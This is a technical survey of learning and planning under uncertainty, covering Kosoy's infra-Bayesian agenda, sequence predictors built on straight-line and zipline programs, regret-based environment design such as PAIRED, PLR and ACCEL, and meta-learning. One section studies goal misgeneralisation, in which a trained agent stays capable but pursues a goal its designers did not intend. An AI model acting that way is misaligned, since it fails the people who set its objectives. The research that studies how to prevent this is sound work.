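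None of the agents in the table plans more than one pull ahead, so the experiment doesn't compare an infra-Bayesian planner with a Bayes-optimal one. Planning further ahead would not make the maxmin agent much less cautious in safe worlds. The agent can only find out whether the better lever is trapped by pulling it, and in a risky world each such pull loses 9.6 on average.

### Towards several steps

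The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes. Aryal and colleagues describe extensions to continuous states, large hypothesis classes and neural networks as open problems. They say some follow-up work is under way, and name multi-step decisions under Knightian uncertainty as the most notable goal.

For the trap bandit, exact planning over all 100 pulls already looks feasible. The agent's set amounts to two environments, one safe and one risky, each averaged over which lever is better. The least favourable prior is therefore a single number, the weight on the risky environment, and finding it would take perhaps a few dozen calls to a Bayesian planner. A catastrophe reveals everything at once, so until one happens the planner has to consider the same 4.4 million belief states as in an ordinary two-lever bandit.

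Problems in which actions change the state are harder, because the offsets depend on what the policy would earn in every branch that did not happen. Computing them requires a complete plan for exponentially many branches. Rectangular sets of distributions avoid this problem. Grünwald and Halpern prove for a single observation that applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in such a set agrees with the original plan, if every distribution gives each possible observation a positive probability. Repeating the argument at every step gives the backward recursion for robust MDPs, which needs no offsets.

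For other sets, a program might use an approximate update that needs less computation. Kosoy suspects that in models where the agent can always return to any state, an update that discards everything except the current state would lose little value. Kosoy also said that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than an elegant update rule.

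## Searching for rich hypothesis classes that can be learned cheaply

Aryal and colleagues' agent works with a few handwritten hypotheses, and the fast learners for robust MDPs keep a separate estimate for every state. Neither method extends to a world with many interacting parts. To address this, Kosoy proposes using a class of hypotheses small enough to compute with and rich enough to be useful. Kosoy conjectures that such a class exists, but so far has candidates for only parts of it.

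### Small MDPs and short programs

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of the research programme that includes infra-Bayesianism, describes hypothesis classes that fail in opposite ways. MDPs with few states are feasible but not rich. An agent can learn and plan in them in polynomial time if they contain no traps (mistakes it can never undo). But the data and computation required grow with the number of states, and a world of twenty objects that can each be in ten conditions has $10^{20}$ states. An agent that uses a plain table of states also has no reason to prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones.

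The class of all short programs with a polynomial time limit is rich but computationally infeasible to learn, even though learning it takes little data. Suppose an unknown program of at most $m$ bits generates a sequence of bits. There are fewer than $2^{m+1}$ such programs, and a predictor with unlimited computing power can predict each bit by a majority vote among the programs that fit the sequence so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so the predictor makes at most $m$ mistakes, however long the sequence is.

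The obstacle is computation, as pseudorandom generators show. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. If a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the generator and its seed together make a short program, so the class contains the outputs of all $2^{128}$ seeds. A predictor that is given the generator can make at most 128 mistakes by voting over the seeds, but this requires running about $3 \times 10^{38}$ programs. Any practical predictor gets about half of the million bits wrong, because doing noticeably better would distinguish the sequence from coin flips. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

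In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) identify a condition that would make this class efficient to learn. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the time-bounded version counts only programs that finish within $t$ steps. Suppose an efficient algorithm could always give an estimate that is at least the Kolmogorov complexity and at most the time-bounded version plus a logarithmic term. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that an efficient algorithm could then predict the output of every short, fast program, including randomised ones.

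For a program of $s$ bits, a sequence of about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ symbols is long enough for the predicted distribution of the next symbol to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, except with probability $\delta$ in a randomly chosen round. If the program has 1,000 bits and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this requires about a million symbols, ignoring constants. The running time is a polynomial in $t^{1/\delta}$, which here is $t^{10}$, so this nominally efficient algorithm might be slow in practice.

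The condition would hold if NP problems were easy on average, but it would also break pseudorandom generators. A generator's million-bit output has a description of perhaps a few thousand bits, while almost every sequence of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. An algorithm that could estimate description lengths could therefore tell the generator's output from coin flips. Requiring success on only most programs doesn't avoid the problem, since Hirahara and Nanashima cite earlier work showing that this weaker kind of prediction is possible only if one-way functions don't exist. If cryptography is sound, a feasible class must leave out pseudorandom generators.

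### Building large hypotheses from small parts

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the properties that the missing class should have. Simpler hypotheses should get higher prior probability, and the class should include sophisticated models of the real world. For each hypothesis, an agent should be able to find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the lengths of the hypothesis's description and the history. If there are no traps, a fast learner should also have low regret. In an infra-Bayesian version, the hypotheses would be sets of environments and would have to meet the same requirements.

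Kosoy is looking for a compositional language, which describes a large environment by how its small parts fit together. In one candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, the parts can run side by side without interacting, or work on different time scales. An agent can compute the best policy for such a model in time polynomial in the length of the model's description. As of 2023, regret bounds and an infra-Bayesian version remained to be worked out.

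Another candidate, string machines, deals with automata, which read symbols one at a time and move between a finite number of states. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Çataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) starts from the problem that algorithms that learn automata take time that grows with the number of states, even if the automaton has a short description. For example, six small automata with 41 states in total can check that the length of a string is divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, but a single automaton that checks everything in one pass needs 30,030 states.

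A string machine keeps the small automata separate and connects them in a diagram. Each part reads a string and can write a new one for the next part. A special component, the meta-vertex, runs machines that other parts have built. According to the project's forum summary, the original framework had no general way to bound running time and no guarantee against exponential growth. For example, thirty parts in a row that each double their input turn one symbol into more than a billion.

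Çataltepe and Kosoy prove conditions that prevent this. In a chain of $N$ parts, the total length of what the parts read stays polynomial in $N$ if only about $\log N$ of them multiply the length of their input, each by a bounded factor, and each part adds at most a polynomial amount. They conjecture that machines without the meta-vertex recognise only patterns that ordinary finite automata can. If so, the advantage of these machines is that their descriptions are shorter. With the meta-vertex, a string machine can recognise palindromes, which no finite automaton can do. These results concern the computation needed to run deterministic machines, and the paper gives no algorithm for learning them.

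### A predictor for repetitive sequences

Kosoy then tried hypotheses that allow several possible next symbols, which are closer to infra-Bayesian sets. In a forum post about the paper *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy reported that this had produced few efficient algorithms. Efficient algorithms came in 2026 for the easier problem of predicting a sequence that a single hypothesis determines completely.

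Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, describes sequences by straight-line programs. A straight-line program is a list of rules, each of which defines a name as a string of symbols and other names. No name may refer back to itself, even indirectly, so the program produces exactly one string. Its size is the total number of symbols and names on the right-hand sides. For example, the rules

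$$X_1 = ab, \qquad X_2 = X_1X_1, \qquad X_3 = X_2X_2$$

produce *abababab*, a string of eight letters, with a program of size six. Each further rule of this kind adds two to the size and doubles the string, so the program for $X_{20}$ has size 40 and produces over a million letters. The repetition need not be regular. Kosoy writes *abracadabra* as $Y\,c\,a\,d\,Y$ with $Y = abra$, which has size nine instead of eleven.

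The prediction algorithm, Lempel-Ziv Plurality (LZP), uses LZ77, a compression method from 1977. LZ77 cuts a string from left to right into pieces, each of which is either a new symbol or the longest stretch that has already occurred. The number of pieces is never larger than the size of the smallest straight-line program for the string.

LZP finds every earlier occurrence of the current piece and counts each as a vote for the symbol that followed it. After *abracada*, the current piece is the last *a*, and the three earlier *a*'s give one vote each to *b*, *c* and *d*. The next letter is *b*, so only the occurrence starting at the first *a* still matches, and it correctly predicts the *r* and *a* that follow. When no earlier occurrence matches, a new piece begins.

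Every mistake eliminates at least half of the voters, so LZP makes at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes within a piece, plus one on its first symbol. For a sequence of $n$ symbols and $m$ pieces, the total is therefore at most

$$m\,(1+\log_2 n).$$

The string from $X_{20}$ has only three pieces: *a*, *b* and everything else. The bound allows 63 mistakes in over a million predictions, and LZP makes at most three.

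LZP stores the pieces instead of the sequence, using on the order of $m(\log n + \log \sigma)$ bits for an alphabet of $\sigma$ symbols. The time per prediction is polynomial in the size of this memory, because LZP counts the votes without decompressing the history. LZP therefore needs little data, memory and time for very repetitive sequences.

The class also avoids the cryptographic obstacle. If the output of a pseudorandom generator had a small straight-line program, LZ77 would compress it and so distinguish it from coin flips. But the class avoids the obstacle by admitting only sequences that repeat themselves. These include many that mathematicians have studied, such as the Fibonacci word, in which each block is the previous two joined together. The size of the Fibonacci word's smallest straight-line program grows only with the logarithm of the word's length.

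### Interleaved patterns

Straight-line programs join blocks end to end, so they are poorly suited to patterns that recur at regular intervals with other symbols in between. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, July 2026) introduces zipline programs, which interleave strings instead. For example, interleaving *abc* with *xyz* gives *axbycz*.

The July paper also defines arithmetic repetition complexity, the smallest number of equations that determine a sequence. Each equation either fixes one symbol or sets two evenly spaced subsequences equal. This number is never larger than the number of LZ77 pieces, so it covers everything that LZP predicts well. Kosoy gives a polynomial-time predictor for this measure but found no useful bound on the memory it needs.

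*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, September 2026) obtains a memory bound by restricting the class to layered zipline programs, where all rules at the same depth interleave the same number of strings, chosen from a fixed list. The table compares the predictors, treating the alphabet and the list as fixed and omitting constants.

| What $m$ counts | Mistakes | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
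| LZ77 pieces | $m \log n$ | $m \log n$ |
| Equations between evenly spaced subsequences | $m \log n$ | No useful bound |
| The most rules at any depth of a layered zipline program, with $q$ numbers on the list | $m \log m\,(\log n)^2$ | $m(\log n)^{q+1}$ |

The memory bound in the last row grows quickly as numbers are added to the list. For a million symbols, the predictor needs at most about 500 separate tables if the list contains 2 and 3, but the limit rises to about 9 million if it contains 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Kosoy leaves open whether greater efficiency requires a less expressive class.

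### The distance to an infra-Bayesian agent

All three papers are about deterministic sequences. The predictors take no actions and receive no rewards, and each hypothesis is a single sequence instead of a set.

The equations in the July paper resemble partial hypotheses, but together they must account for every position, so they can't express Kosoy's example, a hypothesis that every second bit is zero and the others are unspecified. If the unspecified bits are coin flips, a million bits contain roughly 25,000 LZ77 pieces, and LZP's bound allows more than 500,000 mistakes, whereas always guessing zero would produce about 250,000.

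Learning to act is harder than learning to predict. A predictor sees the correct symbol after every mistake, so one mistake can eliminate half of the hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an agent that earns a reward only after typing a secret password. The environment has no traps, and its description is only slightly longer than the password. But as with the combination lock in uninformed Markov games, each failed attempt rules out just one password. A more compact language doesn't change this, so low regret requires more than short descriptions. If the environment does contain traps, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

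Kosoy plans to develop more powerful languages and then extend the results to robust reinforcement learning, which would add actions, rewards and worst cases over sets. The next step would be metacognitive agents, which learn about computations by running programs and might use what they learn to plan around traps. Kosoy sees no barrier in principle and reports concrete leads on random sequences and on maximising rewards, but has not yet published theorems extending these predictors to either.

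### Deep learning as a possible example

Kosoy's main reason to expect that a suitable class exists is the success of deep learning. Kosoy thinks the simplest explanation is that the problems deep learning solves belong to a class that takes little computation to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that networks such as transformers may already serve as learning algorithms for the prior that Kosoy is looking for. Kosoy's grant proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, says that a theory of compositional learning might explain why deep learning generalises, or lead to competing algorithms with strong guarantees.

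The success of deep learning is good evidence that real data have structure that fast algorithms can exploit. It is weaker evidence that a simple mathematical definition captures this structure, or that a learner could exploit it with a proven bound on its mistakes.

Kosoy thinks experiments could, in principle, test whether the new complexity measures describe what networks learn easily. Researchers could train networks on sequences with the same length and symbol frequencies but different complexities, and check whether the number of mistakes follows the measure. The most informative sequences would be those that one measure rates as simple and another rates as complex. If networks learned interleaved sequences with few equations but many LZ77 pieces no more easily than random ones, arithmetic repetition complexity would be a poor model of deep learning.

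The classes could also be too small. Networks can learn to add pairs of numbers that never appeared together in their training data, which they could not do by copying earlier text. A class that explained this would need to include some arithmetic but exclude the arithmetic that makes pseudorandom generators unpredictable.

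## Training against environments chosen to maximise regret

The planners and learners described so far all compute with explicit hypotheses. An alternative is to train a neural network by reinforcement learning while a second process searches for environments in which the network does badly. If the search succeeds, the trained network may act like a worst-case planner without computing a worst case every time it acts.

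*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this approach unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and each setting of the parameters is a level. A teacher, which may be another network or a simple search program, picks the levels, and the agent trains on them in the usual way. The simplest teacher draws levels at random, a method called domain randomisation. The agent then maximises its average reward under a fixed prior over levels, so rare levels have little influence on it.

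### Why the teacher should not minimise reward

Dennis and colleagues use a small payoff table to show what goes wrong with a worst-case teacher that picks the levels in which the agent earns least. To illustrate their numbers, suppose an agent can stay put or search for a goal worth 100. In one level the goal is reachable, and in the other, walls seal it off and searching lowers the agent's payoff by 1. The agent can't tell the levels apart beforehand.

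| Policy | Reward if the goal is reachable | Reward if the goal is sealed off | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Search | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If the agent searches, a teacher that minimises reward seals off the goal. The agent then learns to stay put, which is the maxmin policy. A teacher that maximises regret gains little by sealing off the goal, because no policy could then earn more than 0. This teacher leaves the goal reachable until the agent has learned to search.

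The same thing happened in an experiment with a simulated hopping robot, where the teacher could apply forces to the robot's joints. Once a reward-minimising teacher could apply forces as strong as the robot's own, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

Training on random levels can also produce a poor policy. In another of Dennis and colleagues' examples, one steady policy earns 75 in each of five levels, and five specialist policies each earn 100 in four of the levels and 0 in the other. A specialist's average of 80 is higher than the steady policy's, so an agent trained on random levels becomes a specialist and earns nothing in one level. The specialist's largest regret is 100, and the steady policy's is 25.

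Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, provided that some policy does so and that the gap between success and failure is larger than the differences within either. The proof treats every policy as either succeeding or failing in a level. An agent that picks one of the five specialists at random earns 80 on average in every level. Its regret is 20, less than the steady policy's, but it fails a fifth of the time.

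### PAIRED and its equilibrium

A teacher can't observe regret directly, because that would require knowing the best policy for each level. Dennis and colleagues' method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), uses a second agent as a stand-in for the best policy. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, the antagonist is its rival, and a generator builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

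1. The generator builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play it several times.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best total reward in any of its runs minus the protagonist's average.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

The generator gains nothing from an impossible level, which both agents fail, or from a level that both solve equally well. It has to look for levels that only the antagonist can solve, and it gains most from the easiest of these. In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ of at most $T$ earns $1 - 0.9M/T$. With a limit of 250 steps, a level that the protagonist fails gives a regret of 0.91 if the antagonist solves it in 25 steps, and 0.28 if the antagonist takes 200. The levels therefore tend to become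 harder only as the protagonist improves.

The theoretical argument assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. It also assumes that the generator and the antagonist cannot gain by changing their strategies together. They then act as a single player who picks a level and a rival policy to maximise the protagonist's regret. Whatever this combined player gains, the protagonist loses, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and the protagonist's policy must minimise its maximum regret.

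The assumption about joint changes is essential. Suppose both agents can cross an empty room but can't solve mazes, and the generator builds only empty rooms. The generator would gain nothing by switching to mazes alone, since both agents would fail, and the antagonist would gain nothing by learning to solve mazes alone, since it would never see one. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist may have high regret in every maze. Without the extra assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

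In the main PAIRED experiment, the generator could place up to 50 blocks on a 15-by-15 grid, and the agents saw only a 5-by-5 area around them. PAIRED's protagonist solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a hand-designed maze in 18%. Agents trained by a reward-minimising teacher solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

### Minimax regret as a maxmin rule with offsets

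Minimax regret is closer to infra-Bayesian evaluation than it looks. Let $V^*(\mu)$ be the value of the best policy for environment $\mu$, and let $C$ be the largest $V^*(\mu)$ in the set. Regret is $V^*(\mu) - V(\pi,\mu)$, so minimising the largest regret is the same as solving

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{E}}\big[V(\pi,\mu) + b_\mu\big], \qquad b_\mu = C - V^*(\mu).$$

The expression in brackets is $C$ minus the regret. The offset $b_\mu$ doesn't depend on the agent's policy and is never negative, so each environment together with its offset is an a-measure of scale 1. The smallest offset is zero, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the set also meets Kosoy and Appel's normalisation condition.

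In the hidden-goal example, $C$ is 100. The reachable level gets an offset of 0 and the sealed one an offset of 100. In the worst case, staying put is then worth 0 and searching 99, so a maxmin agent with these offsets searches.

Because the offsets are constants, the minimax theorem for finite sets still applies. A minimax-regret policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior over the levels, and at equilibrium the teacher draws levels from that prior. The multiplicative-weights procedure also works if it adds the offset to each value, but the planner must first find the best policy for every environment on the list. A thousand environments would add a thousand planning problems to the few thousand calls the procedure already makes.

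This rewriting is elementary and leaves out much of the theory. A credal set describes what might happen regardless of the reward function, but these offsets depend on it. They also change what the agent can guarantee. A maxmin policy guarantees a minimum reward, while a minimax-regret policy guarantees only that the agent won't fall too far short of the best achievable reward, which may be very low. The rewriting uses a single set, with no prior over several hypotheses and no update rule. The offsets in an infra-Bayesian update come instead from the reward a policy earns in histories that did not occur. A network trained by PAIRED need not represent either kind of offset, even if its behaviour agrees with the formula.

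### Keeping the levels with the highest regret

Training three networks against one another is difficult, and a simpler method, prioritised level replay (PLR), soon did better. PLR generates levels at random, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for further training. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) connected PLR to the equilibrium argument and found that training on less data would give it a stronger guarantee.

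Suppose a share $p$ of the training comes from a teacher that maximises regret and the rest from random levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the agent's largest regret exceeds the lowest possible by at most $2(1-p)$ times the range of rewards. If half the levels are random, this bound allows any regret. In one of their examples, with rewards between 0 and 1, training on half random levels can raise the largest regret from 0.5 to almost 0.75. Their version, robust PLR, therefore trains the agent's network only on levels in the buffer. The agent plays new random levels only so that the program can score them.

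The table shows average rewards on eight test mazes after 250 million steps of training with up to 25 blocks per level.

| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Reward-minimising teacher | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 |
| Random levels | 0.4 |
| PAIRED with a replay buffer | 0.4 |
| PLR | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 |
| Robust PLR after 500 million steps | 0.7 |

Robust PLR needs 500 million steps to make as many network updates as PLR makes in 250 million. Both versions of PLR overtook PAIRED's published results well before 250 million steps, although PAIRED had trained for three billion steps.

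In the 2020 experiment, PAIRED's generator could place 50 blocks, but the random levels had only 25. When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 50 blocks, agents trained on random levels did better than those trained with PAIRED. PAIRED also did badly at car racing, where its generator drifted towards simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Robust PLR did significantly better than ordinary PLR on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, although it trained on half as much data.

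*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to levels in the buffer and keeps an edited level if its score is high enough. ACCEL can therefore build complicated levels gradually instead of relying on random generation to produce them. It doesn't need a population of agents and can train on a single desktop graphics processor. The theoretical result is similar. If ACCEL reaches a Nash equilibrium, the agent's policy is a minimax-regret policy.

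### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

None of these results guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. In the earlier example of the two patient populations, the planner never settled on one treatment. The mixture of all its choices came close to the best guarantee, but its last choice alone would have guaranteed much less. Environment design normally keeps only the final network. That network can learn to randomise, but the equilibrium theorems don't ensure that it settles on the right mixture. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call for methods with better convergence properties and point to 2025 work by Monette and co-authors.

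A more immediate problem is that the teachers don't maximise the true regret. PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they usually estimate regret from the agent's own results. One common estimate, Maximum Monte Carlo, is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - \hat V(o_t)\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest total reward the agent has ever earned in the level and $\hat V(o_t)$ is the reward that its network predicts at step $t$. Another estimate, positive value loss, measures how much better an episode went than the network had predicted.

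Both estimates can be wrong in either direction. If the agent always earns 1 in a level but its network predicts 0.7, Maximum Monte Carlo estimates the regret at 0.3, although the true regret is zero. If the agent has never solved a solvable level and its network correctly predicts failure, both estimates are zero, although the true regret may be 1.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task tracked the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so the buffers filled with levels the agent had already mastered. They attribute this to the robot's limited view of its surroundings, which makes its network's predictions unreliable.

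They proposed choosing levels by learnability instead. A level that the agent solves with probability $p$ has learnability $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. The figures below are averages over training.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
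| ACCEL buffer, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Levels chosen for learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

Rutherford and colleagues tested the resulting agents on 10,000 random solvable levels and measured each agent's success on the levels where it did worst. Agents trained on learnable levels were more robust than those trained with PLR, ACCEL or random levels. In single-robot navigation, where the researchers could check which levels were solvable, a teacher with nearly exact regret scores did as well as one that used learnability. The earlier methods therefore seem to have done worse because they estimated regret poorly, at least in that task.

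The learnability formula works only for deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. Choosing levels by learnability also loses the equilibrium guarantee, because a solvable level that the agent always fails has the highest regret but a learnability of zero.

Researchers have since tried both routes. *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) look for better approximations to regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead. It notes that computing exact regret requires the optimal policy and is therefore intractable in complex environments.

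### Regret that no training can remove

Even a teacher that measures regret exactly can stop an agent's learning too early. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the agent can't see which arm contains the goal. The arm with the goal gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 however long it trains. If the reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, regret there is always below 1. The teacher therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and a policy that fails every ordinary maze still counts as a minimax-regret policy.

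Beukman and colleagues produced this effect with a game in which one of 64 levers is correct. The right lever earns 1 and a wrong one −1, but both rewards are multiplied by ten in levels where the agent isn't told which lever is right. Guessing in those levels gives a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret can't exceed 2 when the agent is told the answer. Robust PLR with exact regret scores trained the agent almost entirely on levels with a hidden answer, and the agent still chose more or less at random when the answer was visible.

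Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. Once the teacher and the agent have roughly settled, the program fixes the agent's behaviour in every history that can occur in the levels chosen so far. A new teacher then searches the remaining levels for high regret, and the agent changes its behaviour only in histories that are not fixed. They prove that, if every stage reaches equilibrium, the overall regret bound still holds and the largest regret in the remaining levels never rises. In the lever game, the agent pulled the right lever every time the answer was visible. A simulated four-legged robot whose training included unwinnable guessing tasks scored 257 at walking with ReMiDi and −50 with robust PLR.

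Full refinement could take as many stages as there are levels, though the researchers suggest using only a few, such as four. They designed their experiments to show the problem and note that it had not been serious in earlier benchmarks, partly because imprecise regret estimates hide it. More accurate estimates could therefore make the problem more common.

An infra-Bayesian prior over several sets suggests another solution. If the T-mazes and the ordinary mazes are separate hypotheses, the choice between policies that guess evenly in the T-mazes depends only on the ordinary mazes. Training would then use a separate teacher for each group of levels and draw levels from the teachers in fixed proportions. The designer would have to choose the groups and the proportions.

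### Goal misgeneralisation

Minimax regret may also help with goal misgeneralisation, a problem in AI alignment in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching some cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese does almost as well as one that looks for the cheese, so training may produce either.

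Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse this for total rewards between 0 and 1. If the cheese is outside the corner in at most 1% of the training levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner comes within 0.01 of the highest possible average reward. Ordinary training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore produce this policy, which can fail badly once the cheese is usually elsewhere. A teacher that maximises regret would keep moving the cheese away from the corner. If the agent can see the whole level, any policy within 0.01 of the minimax regret also comes within 0.01 of the best average reward, however common each kind of level becomes after training. The guarantee covers only levels that the teacher could have chosen, and it is weaker when part of the level is hidden.

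Maximising the worst-case reward doesn't give this protection if the cheese is unreachable in some mazes, because all policies then tie with a worst-case reward of zero. Subtracting the best achievable reward in each maze from the policy's reward removes the tie.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions in three grid worlds. In the corner task, agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the training levels. All the regret-based methods produced agents that learned the right goal when the rate was 1%, and some did so at lower rates. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every non-zero rate tested, down to one level in 100,000.

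The results were less reliable with estimated regret. In one of the worlds, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, but the test levels had ten keys and three chests, so collecting every key wasted time. An agent is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance when there are few chests, so the program underestimated what was possible in those levels. ACCEL then chose misleading levels and did worse than random training.

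The teacher's success also depends on which levels it can reach. Robust PLR can't replay a level that its random generator never produces. ACCEL can create such levels if its edits can move the cheese. With one version, the agent learned the right goal even though the original training levels never had cheese away from the corner. All these methods assume that the reward function is correct in the rare levels. If it gives the wrong reward there, a teacher that seeks out rare levels will train the agent on the error.

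### The cost of computing regret exactly

A designer might prefer to compute the regret of a trained policy instead of estimating it. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing the regret is hard even for rectangular sets, where a planner can find a policy's worst-case reward state by state.

The difficulty comes from the offset. The best achievable value depends on the same transition probabilities as the policy's own value, so nature can't pick its worst choice in each state without considering what that choice does to the best policy. A related problem, comparing two fixed policies, shows what can happen. Suppose a step leads to a prize with probability $1-x$ and to a side room with probability $x$, where $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1. One policy returns from the side room to try again, and the other gives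 up. With a prize worth 2 and a discount factor of one-half, the difference between their values is

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}.$$

This is zero at both ends of the interval and peaks at about 0.072 when $x$ is about 0.54. A planner that checked only the corners of the set would rate the policies equally.

Engelen and colleagues also use logic problems to construct hard cases. Nature chooses a truth value separately for each occurrence of a variable in a formula. One policy earns a unit of reward if every clause holds, and another picks a variable at random and loses a unit if all its occurrences have the same value. The gap between the policies' expected rewards can reach 2 only if the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise, with $n$ variables, it is at most $2 - 1/n$. A further construction makes one policy optimal in every environment, which turns the gap into a regret. A program that could always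 check regret bounds quickly could therefore also recognise unsatisfiable formulas quickly, which is a coNP-hard problem.

The results below are for stationary policies, also called memoryless.

| Task | Separate set for each state and action | Any set with linear constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given policy's regret is below a threshold | coNP-hard | As hard as checking that a polynomial is never positive on a bounded region |
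| Decide whether some policy can achieve a regret below a threshold | NP-hard and coNP-hard | At least as hard as the polynomial problem |

Polynomial memory is enough for all of these tasks, so in that sense they are no harder than finite-horizon planning with a hidden state. The proofs concern worst-case inputs and don't rule out good approximations for particular models. They also don't cover policies with memory, which can reduce regret by learning which environment they are in.

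Engelen and colleagues suggest a compromise between a single memoryless policy and full Bayesian planning. A program prepares several memoryless policies in advance, and a bandit algorithm identifies which works best in the actual environment. In a simulated data centre with 330 states, a single policy had an estimated regret of 14.28, compared with 3.86 for the best of two policies and 0.80 for the best of ten. Preparing the policies took about 46 minutes. The regret figures apply only if the agent already knows which policy to use. With ten policies, the bandit algorithm had identified the best one in only about half of the runs after 10,000 trials, though the policy it recommended by then was usually almost as good.

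## Meta-learning: networks that learn to plan under uncertainty

Environment design controls which environments a network trains on. When an environment has features the network can't see at first, such as which arm of a maze contains the goal, the network must also learn about them after training. Meta-learning trains a network on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. In the memory-based version, the network adapts without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the ideal case, it behaves like a Bayes-optimal planner.

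### Learning with fixed weights

A recurrent network has a memory, which is a list of numbers that it rewrites at every step. If $w$ stands for its weights, the network computes

$$y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the newest input (such as the last action and its reward), $s_{t-1}$ is the memory from the previous step, and $y_t$ is the output (such as a probability for each action). The weights work like a program's code, and the memory works like its variables. A program can learn about two levers by counting the wins and losses on each, even though its code never changes.

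Training repeats three steps:

1. The training program draws an environment at random from a fixed distribution of tasks and doesn't tell the network which one it is.
2. It resets the memory to a standard starting state, and the network acts for one episode.
3. After a batch of episodes, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase the total reward.

The reset erases what the network has learned about one environment before the next one begins, so the network does well only if its weights encode a good way of learning.

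### Why the ideal result is Bayes-optimal

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this training leads towards the Bayes-optimal policy. Let $\zeta(\mu)$ be the probability that the program draws environment $\mu$, and let $G_n$ be the total discounted reward in episode $n$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the average over many episodes approaches

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n \;\to\; \sum_{\mu}\zeta(\mu)\,V(\pi,\mu).$$

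The Bayes-optimal policy, with the distribution of training tasks as its prior, maximises the right-hand side. If the network can represent that policy and training finds the best weights, the network will be Bayes-optimal for its training tasks without anyone having to program Bayes' rule.

The network learns its belief updates from the training data. Suppose it has to predict coin flips, and the program draws each coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1. Coins that favour heads produce more of the episodes that begin with heads, heads, tails. Of all the episodes that begin this way, 60% continue with heads, so a network that minimises its prediction error has to learn to answer 0.6 after that history, which is also the probability given by Bayes' rule. BAMCP, the tree-search planner, also relies on filtering samples by their history, but it has to draw new samples at every decision.

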